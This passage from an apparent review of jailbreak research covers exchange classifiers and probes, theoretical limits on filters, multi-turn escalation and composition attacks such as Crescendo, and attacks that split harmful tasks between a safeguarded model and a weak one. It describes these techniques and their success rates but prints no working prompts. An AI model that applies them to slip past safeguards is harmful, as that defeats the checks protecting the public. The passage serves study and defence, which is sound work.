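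Another approach is to teach the model that a disguise should make no difference. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs a plain request for a harmful task with a disguised version of the same request. A teacher model refuses the plain version, and training pushes the student to respond to the disguised version in the same way. This requires examples of disguises, so developers still have to worry about which disguises their examples cover.

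A model can also write down what a request is really for before answering it. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote the training examples for this and was told which harmful instruction each request concealed. Simply asking an existing model to identify the purpose is less reliable. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that this worked poorly against complex jailbreaks, because a request can contain instructions that mislead the model analysing it.

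### Reading the request and the answer together

Judging the model's answer is easier than judging the request, because the answer may spell out what the user hid in the request. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue for judging outputs in training, because decisions based on a prompt's apparent purpose are unreliable when users conceal their real purpose. But an answer can be hard to interpret without the request.

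Cunningham and colleagues found both problems in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They got past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without seeing the request.

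Disguises like these also make the model less capable. The researchers tested two attacks that combined both techniques, measuring Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. An attacker may therefore get past the safeguards and still receive a poor answer. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, and a newer model might lose less accuracy under the same disguises.

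Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the request and then reassesses the exchange after each batch of tokens the model writes. When a model reassembles a fragmented request, the result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block, so an attack hidden in the request can become obvious a few lines into the answer.

Human testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. As mentioned earlier, the testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the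 2 worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the new one did not do better simply by refusing more. It was also still the standard input classifier, with no special training. This suggests that it did better because it had more information.

The larger size of the new output judge could also explain the result. A cleaner test would control for size by giving the same classifier the answer alone and then the answer with the request. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in models could have affected the result in either direction, since a more capable model may be better at refusing but also better at following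 requests that are disguised in complicated ways.

The difference between the two systems could also be due to chance. If they were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities were spread randomly across all the queries, the second test would contain 2 or fewer about 25% of the time. Results from two later systems that also judge whole exchanges make chance less likely. One had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and the other had 1 in about 198,000. Together, the three exchange-based systems had 8 in 993,000, and a difference this large from the older system would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the later systems also used newer classifiers, and the testing programme changed, so we can't tell from the combined figures how much of the improvement came from the extra context. Experts outside the programme still found attacks on the first of the later systems that worked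 across its target questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Programs that no checker can judge

Better classifiers can lower the error rate, but several theoretical results concern whether any filter could be fully reliable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge text by its meaning, starting with text that contains a computer program. Whether a program is acceptable depends on what it does when it runs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

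As a harmless example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "party". Such a checker could also tell whether any program $Q$ ever finishes, because we could give it a new program that runs $Q$ silently and prints "party" once $Q$ has finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish.

Rice's theorem, a result about programs, also limits filters for language models. A filter that correctly sorted all text into acceptable and unacceptable would have to sort all text that describes programs, which the theorem shows is impossible.

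The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real services, which limit both, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also rules out only perfect filters. A filter could block every harmful program by refusing any it cannot verify, but it would also refuse many harmless ones. And the theorem does not imply that a filter will often misjudge the requests people actually send.

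### Answers in code

The other argument holds even for short texts. For example, Ana could tell her friend to say "it looks like rain" if the party is on. Anyone who overheard only the reply would take it for a remark about the weather.

Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all texts of at most $n$ tokens, and let $P$ be the set of texts that the filter permits. An invertible transformation $g$ turns each text into another, and $g^{-1}$ recovers the original. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any such transformation to its answer. They also assume that if a text $x$ is forbidden, the coded text $g(x)$ must also be forbidden when the user can decode it. The filter receives only the answer and has no information about which codes the user knows.

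Now suppose that the filter permits some text $a$ and forbids some text $b$. Some invertible transformation turns $b$ into $a$. The model might have composed $b$ and then applied that transformation, in which case a user who knows the code could recover $b$ from $a$. By the second assumption, the filter should have forbidden $a$, which contradicts the supposition. The filter must therefore permit everything or nothing:

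$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n.$$

The proof treats any text that could carry a forbidden message as if it did. A real filter can use probabilities and permit "it looks like rain" because people who say it are nearly always talking about the weather. The proof also relies on a code made to fit two particular texts, and a user who knew the forbidden text well enough to build that code would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that a real attacker would need a general-purpose code, such as encryption, which works on any text.

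That makes the assumption about the model's abilities important. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy shows that encoding an answer can make a model much less competent, though a model that can run programs could use one to do the encoding. The result also depends on the filter seeing only the answer. If Ana explains the code in her question, anyone who hears both the question and the answer can work out what her friend meant.

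### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Filters are usually much faster than the models they guard, since a service that checks every request wants each check to use little computing power.

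The proof depends on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$ before starting. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to square the number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

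The rest of the construction hides a message in innocent-looking text. People can phrase ordinary requests in many ways, and a program that imitates them uses random numbers to choose the words. Ball and colleagues replace those random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the prompt reads like any other. They then define a modified model that recovers the numbers from the wording, spends $t$ steps solving the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On ordinary prompts, the modified model almost always behaves like the original. A filter with far fewer than $t$ steps cannot find the hidden request, so it must either let these prompts through or block innocent ones too.

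The formal theorem covers only filters that run in much less than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some $\varepsilon$ below 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model needed a million steps, the filter would have to use far fewer than a thousand. The theorem does not rule out a filter that uses, say, a tenth of the model's computing power. It also shows only that a model that searches a prompt's wording for encrypted puzzles could exist, and nobody trains models to do this. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked just as artificial, including one that cost users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network more than $60 million in 2016.

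The comparison with ordinary jailbreaks is looser but still useful. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter may process an input much less thoroughly than the model does. The filter might be a small classifier that processes the input in one quick pass, while the model can reason at length as it writes. A nested request that takes several steps to untangle could get past the filter for that reason alone, without cryptography.

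Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for models that cooperate with an attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attacker can encrypt a harmful request so that no efficient filter can detect it, even one that runs for longer than the model. The same is true if the model publishes an encryption key and keeps the decryption key secret. A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of blocking them also fails if the hidden message can survive the rewriting. This result depends on robust methods for hiding signals in text, which researchers have not yet fully achieved.

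The final result from Ball and colleagues concerns filters that see both the prompt and the answer. It assumes an imaginary oracle that scores how harmful any answer is, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They construct a model and an oracle for which harmful answers contain a hidden puzzle so slow to solve that no efficient filter can tell them from safe ones. As a more realistic example of harm that is hard to recognize, they imagine a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the proof does not consider an oracle that someone could compute. The result therefore concerns harm that nobody can recognize in a reasonable time, even with the full answer.

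### A judge as capable as the model

Some of these limits disappear if the judge can do everything the model can and sees the whole exchange.

| Obstacle | Does it remain for such a judge? |
|---|---|
| No procedure can predict what every program will do | Yes for unlimited programs, but no for a single run with a time limit, which the judge can repeat |
| The answer is in a code | No if the exchange reveals the code, yes if the user and model agreed on it elsewhere |
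| The request takes too long to untangle | No |
| The model holds a secret key | Yes, unless the judge can use the key |
| Nobody can recognize the harm in a reasonable time | Yes |

The remaining obstacles mostly don't apply to the usual nested request. A user of a public model normally shares no secret with it and has to explain any unusual code in the request. The answer must also be clear enough for the user to use, so an equally knowledgeable judge should usually be able to recognize its purpose.

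Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would defeat its own purpose, because the service could use the filter in place of the untrusted model and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. But judging an answer and writing one are different jobs, so a service might reasonably pay for a second copy of its model to do the judging. The concern about the filter's safety is harder to dismiss, since the instructions in a nested request can mislead a capable judge as well.

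An option that takes less computation is to reuse the internal activity that the guarded model already produces as it processes text. The last system built by Cunningham and colleagues includes a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of this activity at each token. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The limits on weak filters described by Ball and colleagues apply only to filters outside the model, so they do not cover a probe.

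The researchers had to train the probe to cope with harm that appears late. Suppose that two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful. If training labelled every token of the harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Instead, they weighted the training error at token $i$ by

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\bar z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\bar z_j/\tau)},$$

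where $\bar z_i$ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless have low scores and count for little, so the probe can treat the opening as innocent and still react when the harm appears.

In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as the separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they tended to miss different attacks.

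## Harm spread across the turns of a conversation

Ana could get the secret out of one friend in two ways. She might start with small talk and work up to asking why he can't meet her on Saturday. If he remembers the earlier conversation, that question reveals what she is trying to find out. Or she might ask him about the bakery, the folding chairs and her cousin's plans, instead of asking three different people. No single answer reveals the party, but the three together do.

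The first approach is escalation, in which a late turn is harmful when read in context. The second is composition, in which every turn stays acceptable and only the whole is harmful. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, give composition an exact definition. Let $x_t$ be the request at turn $t$ and $y_t$ the answer. $\text{LocalBad}$ is 1 if an exchange is harmful on its own, and $\text{Fail}$ is 1 if the whole conversation is harmful. Composition occurs when

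$$\text{LocalBad}(x_t, y_t) = 0 \ \text{for every } t, \quad \text{but} \quad \text{Fail}(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N) = 1.$$

This difference matters for training because an escalation contains a turn that the model should refuse and an answer that a grader can recognize as harmful, while in composition the answer that completes the set may look no worse than the first one.

In both cases the model can read the whole conversation. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a classifier that receives only the newest message cannot always be both safe and useful, but the model has more information than such a classifier. So it is not obvious why a model that refuses single harmful requests should fail when the harm arrives over several turns.

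### What single requests do not teach

One reason is that the training data contain no conversations. Refusal training on single requests adjusts how the model answers a request $x$ that arrives alone. In a conversation, the answer depends on a history $h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$ of user messages $u$ and the model's own answers $a$. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show that success on the single requests guarantees nothing about these histories. Two models can score identically on every training example while one gives an unsafe answer at every turn of some conversation and the other never does. Small risks also add up. If the chance of a first unsafe answer is at least $p$ at each turn, then the chance of at least one in $T$ turns is at least

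$$1 - (1-p)^T,$$

which is about 40% for a 5% risk over ten turns.

Although models do generalize beyond their training examples, many still fail when harm is spread across a conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that image-and-text models whose safety training used only single requests lost over 40% of their safety when tested on conversations instead. In *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), the rejection rate for malicious coding requests was lower in conversations than for single requests, by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

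More training on single requests can make a model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues applied seven existing methods to Llama-3.1-8B, all with the same 400 single-request examples. Five of the seven left the model more vulnerable to these attacks, on average, than before. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, all of the existing methods did.

Developers could add conversations to the training data, but then they have to decide at which turn the model should refuse. If it refuses too early, it turns away people who had ordinary reasons for asking the same opening questions, but if it waits too long, it has already given the help.

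Datasets label harm that spreads across turns in different ways. Zhou and colleagues gave each turn one of four labels, from benign to malicious, for the risk that had built up by that point. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), people labelled the type and severity of harm, and a language model then wrote an explanation for each turn. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), some datasets label any conversation with a malicious attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only those in which the attempt worked. A detector trained on the second kind learns to classify failed attacks as safe.

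Composition makes labelling harder still. La Malfa and colleagues treat a turn as unsafe to answer if answering it could lead to harm even when the model refuses everything afterwards. In an escalation, that turn usually looks worse than the earlier ones, but in composition it may be whichever piece comes last. If Ana asks about the bakery and the chairs, her friend should keep quiet about whichever she asks about last. The same question needs different labels in different conversations, so the model cannot learn the right response from the question's wording.

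Learning from good labels may be the easier part. TurnGate is a monitor that decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes it as blocking at the earliest turn that enables harm. Its original training scored each decision partly by what happened in all later turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that TurnGate did almost as well when training scored each decision only by its own turn.

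The model's own earlier answers also make it more likely to comply. By the last turn, the model has written most of the conversation. In the three-turn attacks that La Malfa and colleagues studied, the attackers wrote about 150 to 230 tokens and the models wrote roughly 1,000 to 3,200. Because a language model continues text, several helpful answers on a subject make another one likely. Crescendo, a well-known escalation attack, depends on this. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) explains that Crescendo's questions look harmless and refer back to what the model has already written. Training on single requests gives the model no examples of stopping after it has started to help.

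It is less clear how often this pull decides the outcome. Wei and colleagues took successful attacks by two automated attackers, removed the earliest requests, and ran the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new answers. On average, about half the requests were enough to get equally far. For attacks that had taken two turns, the averages imply that the last request alone was enough in 54% of cases for one attacker and 64% for the other. The model's earlier answer cannot have been essential in those cases. But some replays may have succeeded by luck, which would make the earlier turns look less important than they were.

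### Comparing conversations with single requests

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, set out to measure the gap on a large scale. Their test set contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims in 26 categories. They built it in rounds, in each of which fine-tuned language models wrote the attacker's side of the conversations, the researchers ran these scripts against a group of models, and automated judges scored the answers. The researchers kept the scripts that succeeded reliably and used them to train the models that wrote the next round. Another model rewrote the scripts that worked only in some cases. The scripts are fixed in advance, so the attacker does not react to the model's answers.

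For the comparison, they used a different attack generator to write single-turn prompts with the same harmful aims. Each prompt or conversation got one try. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn prompts had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate by up to 44.8%, apparently in percentage points. A developer who tested only single requests could therefore wrongly conclude that a model was safe in a particular category.

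The size of the gap is harder to trust, because several features of the comparison favour the conversations. Song and colleagues chose scripts that had already succeeded, but did not select the single-turn prompts in the same way. The single-turn prompts also came from a different generator, which may have been weaker. The researchers picked the five categories for their low single-turn success rates. Some of those rates were probably low by chance, in which case almost any second measurement would have been higher.

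The results are also uncertain because the judges disagree. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83.3% of the conversations as successful and another counted 26.6%. When people checked a sample of that model's answers, they agreed with the first judge 77% of the time and with the second only 13%. But the first judge marked 60% of the harmless answers as harmful.

### More turns or more tries

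In 2025, some researchers argued that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn attacks largely because they allow repeated tries. An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase and ask again, so a ten-turn conversation may amount to ten attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, even if earlier turns have no effect on the model.

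Early evidence that models are especially weak in conversations did not isolate the effect of having more turns. *M2S* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-turn attacks against strong defences had success rates below 10%. The human attackers were also more skilful and could revise their approach as they went.

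MultiBreak shows how much repetition alone can raise an attack's success rate. When Song and colleagues ran the same scripts up to ten times instead of once, success rose from 63.0% to 95.7% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.6% to 77.9% against the DeepSeek model, according to the same judge. The gain against DeepSeek is larger than any they found from adding turns. Repetition during testing cannot explain their comparison with single-turn prompts, since each script got one try. But the scripts had already survived many tries while the researchers were building the collection.

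In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly by limiting how much attackers could search. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful tasks, first with the original papers' settings and up to 50 interactions with the model, then with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives attack success rates in percent against GPT-5.

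| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions | Up to 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |

Three of the attacks lost between 20 and 35 points when they had a smaller budget. Foot-In-The-Door lost little with the smaller budget, but it lost almost all its success under the stricter judging. Crescendo hardly changed with the budget on all four models tested, so its success does not depend on many attempts. But 10 interactions still give an attacker more chances than one, and Zhang and colleagues did not include a single-turn attacker with the same budget.

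Newer models are harder to attack in conversation, but extra turns still help the attacker. Wei and colleagues gave X-Teaming five turns on the same 159 tasks, and it succeeded on 13.8% of them against GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five more turns in the same conversations raised the totals to 22.0% and 54.7%. The increase could come from the attacker's additional tries or from the longer conversation history.

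*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained single-turn and multi-turn attackers against AI agents. On the hardest tasks, their peak success rates were similar, at 73.1% for single-turn and 77.4% for multi-turn, when the single-turn attacker had a larger token budget. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) argues instead that the conversation history changes how the model responds, and that randomness in sampling does not explain the failures. This answers only part of the repeated-tries argument, because an attacker who learns from each refusal can find a better request without relying on luck, and that request might have worked just as well at the start of a new conversation.

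Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same attacker the same number of messages, either all in one conversation or each in a new one. In both conditions, the attacker would remember the earlier answers and could adapt to them. The target model, tasks, judge and stopping rules would stay the same. Any difference in results would come from the earlier turns in the model's context rather than from the attacker's extra chances. Researchers could also place the final message after an unrelated harmless conversation, to check whether length alone makes the model less likely to refuse.

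Published results rarely allow such a comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare success rates across multi-turn studies because they differ in tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, whether the conversation resets between trials and whether success means one harmful response or the completion of a harmful task. This definition of success largely determines whether a study measures escalation or composition.

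The results of the proposed experiment would also need to be interpreted differently for each structure. If an escalation works equally well in separate conversations, the history contributed little. But a composed attack only needs the model to answer each piece, whether or not earlier turns influence it. Moving the pieces to separate conversations could make the attack more successful, because they would no longer appear together in the model's context.

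### Training that narrows the gap

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on about 10,000 malicious coding prompts, around a third of which were conversations of up to five turns. On their own tests, rejection rates rose by about 25 percentage points on average. The best model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, rejected 88.5% of prompts from categories included in training, up from 60%, and 71% of prompts from a malware category left out of training, up from 38%. Fine-tuning hardly changed its coding ability.

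These gains are large, but they don't show that the models learned to recognize harm spread across turns. The tests mix conversations with single requests, and the held-out category is a new topic rather than a new attack family. The models also improved on outside test sets, but those contain only single requests. The coding benchmarks consist of ordinary programming problems, so a model could score well on them and still refuse legitimate security questions more often than before.

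*SaFeR-Steer* also reports that training on conversations improved both single-turn and multi-turn safety. But defending against escalation may not require training on conversations. Li and colleagues developed TRACE, a training method that uses only single requests, and tested it on seven multi-turn attacks. Each of TRACE's 400 training examples consists of a harmful request, a safe response and a rejected response.

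TRACE changes which words in a response receive most of the training. Suppose that a safe response begins "I cannot help". The word "cannot" is an obvious sign of refusal, but the model has to choose "I" first, and "I" could also begin a harmful answer. For each token $j$ of the safe response, Li and colleagues compute $r_j$, the difference between the log-probability that the original model gives the token and the log-probability from a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. They then add up these differences from that token onwards:

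$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}.$$

$\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit a token gets for what follows it. Training gives more weight to tokens whose $G_j$ is high relative to the rest of the response. For the rejected response, TRACE selects a few positions and lowers the probability of both the original token and its likely replacements. It also penalizes large changes to the model to protect the model's general abilities.

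Across five models and seven attacks, the average attack success rate was 29% with TRACE, compared with about 52% for the best existing method on each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 59.9% before training to 27.1% after. Removing the credit for later words, by setting $\lambda$ to zero, raised the average to 43.6%. The improvement was uneven, and X-Teaming still succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% against one of the Qwen models.

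Some of the protection came from refusing more often. On safe prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A version of TRACE with a different setting refused 12.2% and still held the average attack success rate to 31.3%. An older method, W-DOOR, had a similar refusal rate of 11.8% but let 59.3% of attacks through. TRACE therefore stopped far more attacks at a similar refusal rate, but XSTest uses single prompts and doesn't measure how often a model refuses late in a long, legitimate conversation.

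Li and colleagues also work out when training on single requests should carry over to conversations. Let $Q(c)$ be the probability that the model's next token is unsafe at some point $c$ in a conversation, and let $\bar{c}$ be a point in a training example with the same harmful aim. Suppose that training cuts the unsafe probability at $\bar{c}$ by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. Suppose also that moving between the training example and the conversation changes the unsafe probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, both before and after training. Then

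$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(c).$$

The result guarantees an improvement at that point only if $\Delta$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$, meaning that training reduces the harm by more than the two changes of setting can undo. It guarantees nothing at points with no matching training example, where the risk could rise.

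This helps explain why the method suits escalation. An escalation usually ends in the kind of answer that a single harmful request would also produce, so a match is likely to exist. A composed attack may have no match, because the answer to its last piece is ordinary text that training on single requests never treats as unsafe. The test also favours escalation, since Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if a judge finds a successful answer at any turn.

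La Malfa and colleagues trained directly on composition by extending self-play to three-turn conversations. The attacker and defender used the same frozen language model, each with its own small set of trainable parameters. After each turn, a judge estimated the conversation's harmful progress so far on a scale from 0 to 100. The attacker earned reward for each increase and the defender lost the same amount, with a further reward for the final outcome. Scoring every turn avoids having to label one turn as the place to stop.

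La Malfa and colleagues also prove that if the game includes only malicious conversations, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy, so the defender gains nothing by being useful. They therefore trained on 900 benign tasks and 815 malicious ones, and rewarded helpful answers to the benign tasks.

The table shows results against the untrained attacker, in percent. The held-out tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks, while WildJailbreak is a separate set. The figures after training are averages over three saved versions of each model.

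| Model and test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benign refusals before | Benign refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, held-out tasks | 17.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma, held-out tasks | 63.0 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 36.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek, held-out tasks | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Qwen's results are the most encouraging. Its attack success rate roughly halved on both tests, far more than the rise in benign refusals could explain. Gemma's result on WildJailbreak is much weaker. Refusing an extra 10.5% of conversations at random would have lowered its attack success rate from 42.1% to about 37.7%, which is most of the drop to the 36.2% it reached. The same calculation gives about 59% on the held-out tasks, so Gemma did learn to tell some attacks from benign requests there.

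Training the defender also helped against a trained attacker. In a separate test of Qwen's strongest version, it cut the attacker's success rate from 23.5% to 10.9%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 2.1% to 7.4%. Half of the tasks in that test came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that 475 of AdvBench's 520 tasks were in the pool from which they drew the training data, although they describe AdvBench as outside the training distribution in their main text.

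It is uncertain how much of this improvement is specific to composition. The figures in the table come from Qwen's untrained attacker, which often moved gradually towards its goal, and this is closer to escalation than to composition. WildJailbreak is also an imperfect test, because many of its tasks cannot be split up. When the researchers had one model split 40,000 of them and another check whether the pieces kept the original meaning, only 38.8% passed. After training, Qwen also refused more often on the first turn, when there are no earlier pieces to combine, so it may have learned to be wary of certain subjects as well as to connect one turn with another.

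La Malfa and colleagues also tested the defenders against Crescendo, an escalation attack that was not part of their training. Crescendo's success rate fell from 73% to 61% against Gemma. It fell from 28% to 27% against Qwen and from 6.5% to 5.8% against DeepSeek, differences that could easily be due to chance. For two of the three models, training against harm split across turns gave no measurable protection against harm that builds up gradually.

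## Tasks split into separately harmless requests

If Ana asks the baker, the neighbour and her cousin one question each, all three can follow any sensible rule about secrets and still help her spoil the surprise.

A disguised request asks for something the model should refuse, so answering it is a mistake that developers can label and train on. In a decomposition, by contrast, no single answer has to be prohibited, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. A model that answers every piece may be following its developer's policy correctly, and better refusal training would only make it follow that policy more reliably. Developers could forbid the pieces, but people with ordinary reasons ask for the same help, so labeling a piece as either acceptable or prohibited would be wrong for some of the people who send it.

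Sun and colleagues include a task in their tests only if it meets several conditions. The service must refuse the whole task, since otherwise there is no need to split it. The attacker must be unable to complete the task alone, since otherwise the model's answers add nothing. Each piece must be a request that the service should allow when it sees nothing else, and the combined answers must be enough to complete the task when no single answer is. Some experiments on decomposition don't meet all of these conditions.

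### Dividing the work between models

Attackers can split a task between models. The most capable commercial models refuse harmful tasks, while weaker models that anyone can download often have less refusal training, and users can remove what there is. An attacker can ask a capable model for useful information without revealing its purpose, then have a weaker model use the answers to complete the harmful task.

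Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested attacks that split a task between two models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observe that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the hard part to a strong model with safeguards and the easy part to a weak model that does not refuse, so only the requests to the strong model have to look harmless.

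In one experiment, the task was to produce a working program that contained a particular security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. When they combined a strong model with a weak one, the strong model did the ordinary programming, and the requests it received never mentioned the flaw. They also had each weak model do both parts by itself, to check whether splitting the task was enough without a strong model. The table shows success rates in percent.

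| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. Every weak model did better with its help, by between 4 and about 40 percentage points. Splitting the task without a strong model hardly helped Llama 2 70B and made the two Mistral models worse, so the improvement came from the strong model's work.

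GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, which is a weak check on code. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to produce explicit images, which the stronger image model refuses to make. They labelled the results by hand rather than relying on GPT-4, without knowing which method had produced each image. Combining two models succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time on three sets of 100 prompts, while the best results for a single model were 4%, 2% and 12%.

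The strong model can also help without working on the harmful task. In a third experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, it solved only harmless related problems, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The best pair of models succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the weak model alone. With 130 tasks, that difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks might have worked more often on some tasks. Their argument does not depend on which method works best, because a developer could in principle stop all jailbreaks by making the strong model always follow its policy, and the combined attacks would still work. Anthropic's outside testing of Fable 5.1 fits this pattern. Four attempts that used permitted requests made progress, and all four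 needed a second model.

### Questions that weak models cannot answer

Two of the weak models in the programming experiment succeeded about a quarter of the time without any help. To measure what a strong model adds, researchers need tasks that a weak model cannot do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) set out to build such a collection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They define the misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

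$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

They began with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them into 4,800 more dangerous ones. Three strong models with few restrictions agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of those 4,042. From the refused questions, the researchers kept only the ones that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table shows the percentage of the biology questions that an attacker got right with each strong model. The best jailbreak is the most successful of the four tried on that model, and the last column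 shows the better of two versions of decomposition.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
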